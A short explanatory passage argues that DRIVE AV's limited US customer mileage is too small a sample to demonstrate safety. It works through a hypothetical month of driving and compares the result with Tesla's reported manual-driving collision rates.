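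DRIVE AV has too little customer mileage in the United States for its crash record to be good evidence of its safety. If 200 of the selected Californian customers due to get access from December each drove 30 miles a day with it for a month, they would cover 186,000 miles. A month without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one per 62,000 miles. By Tesla's figures, people driving its cars manually in North America have a major collision every one to five million miles, depending on the type of road. DRIVE AV would therefore need millions of miles without a crash to show that it is as safe.
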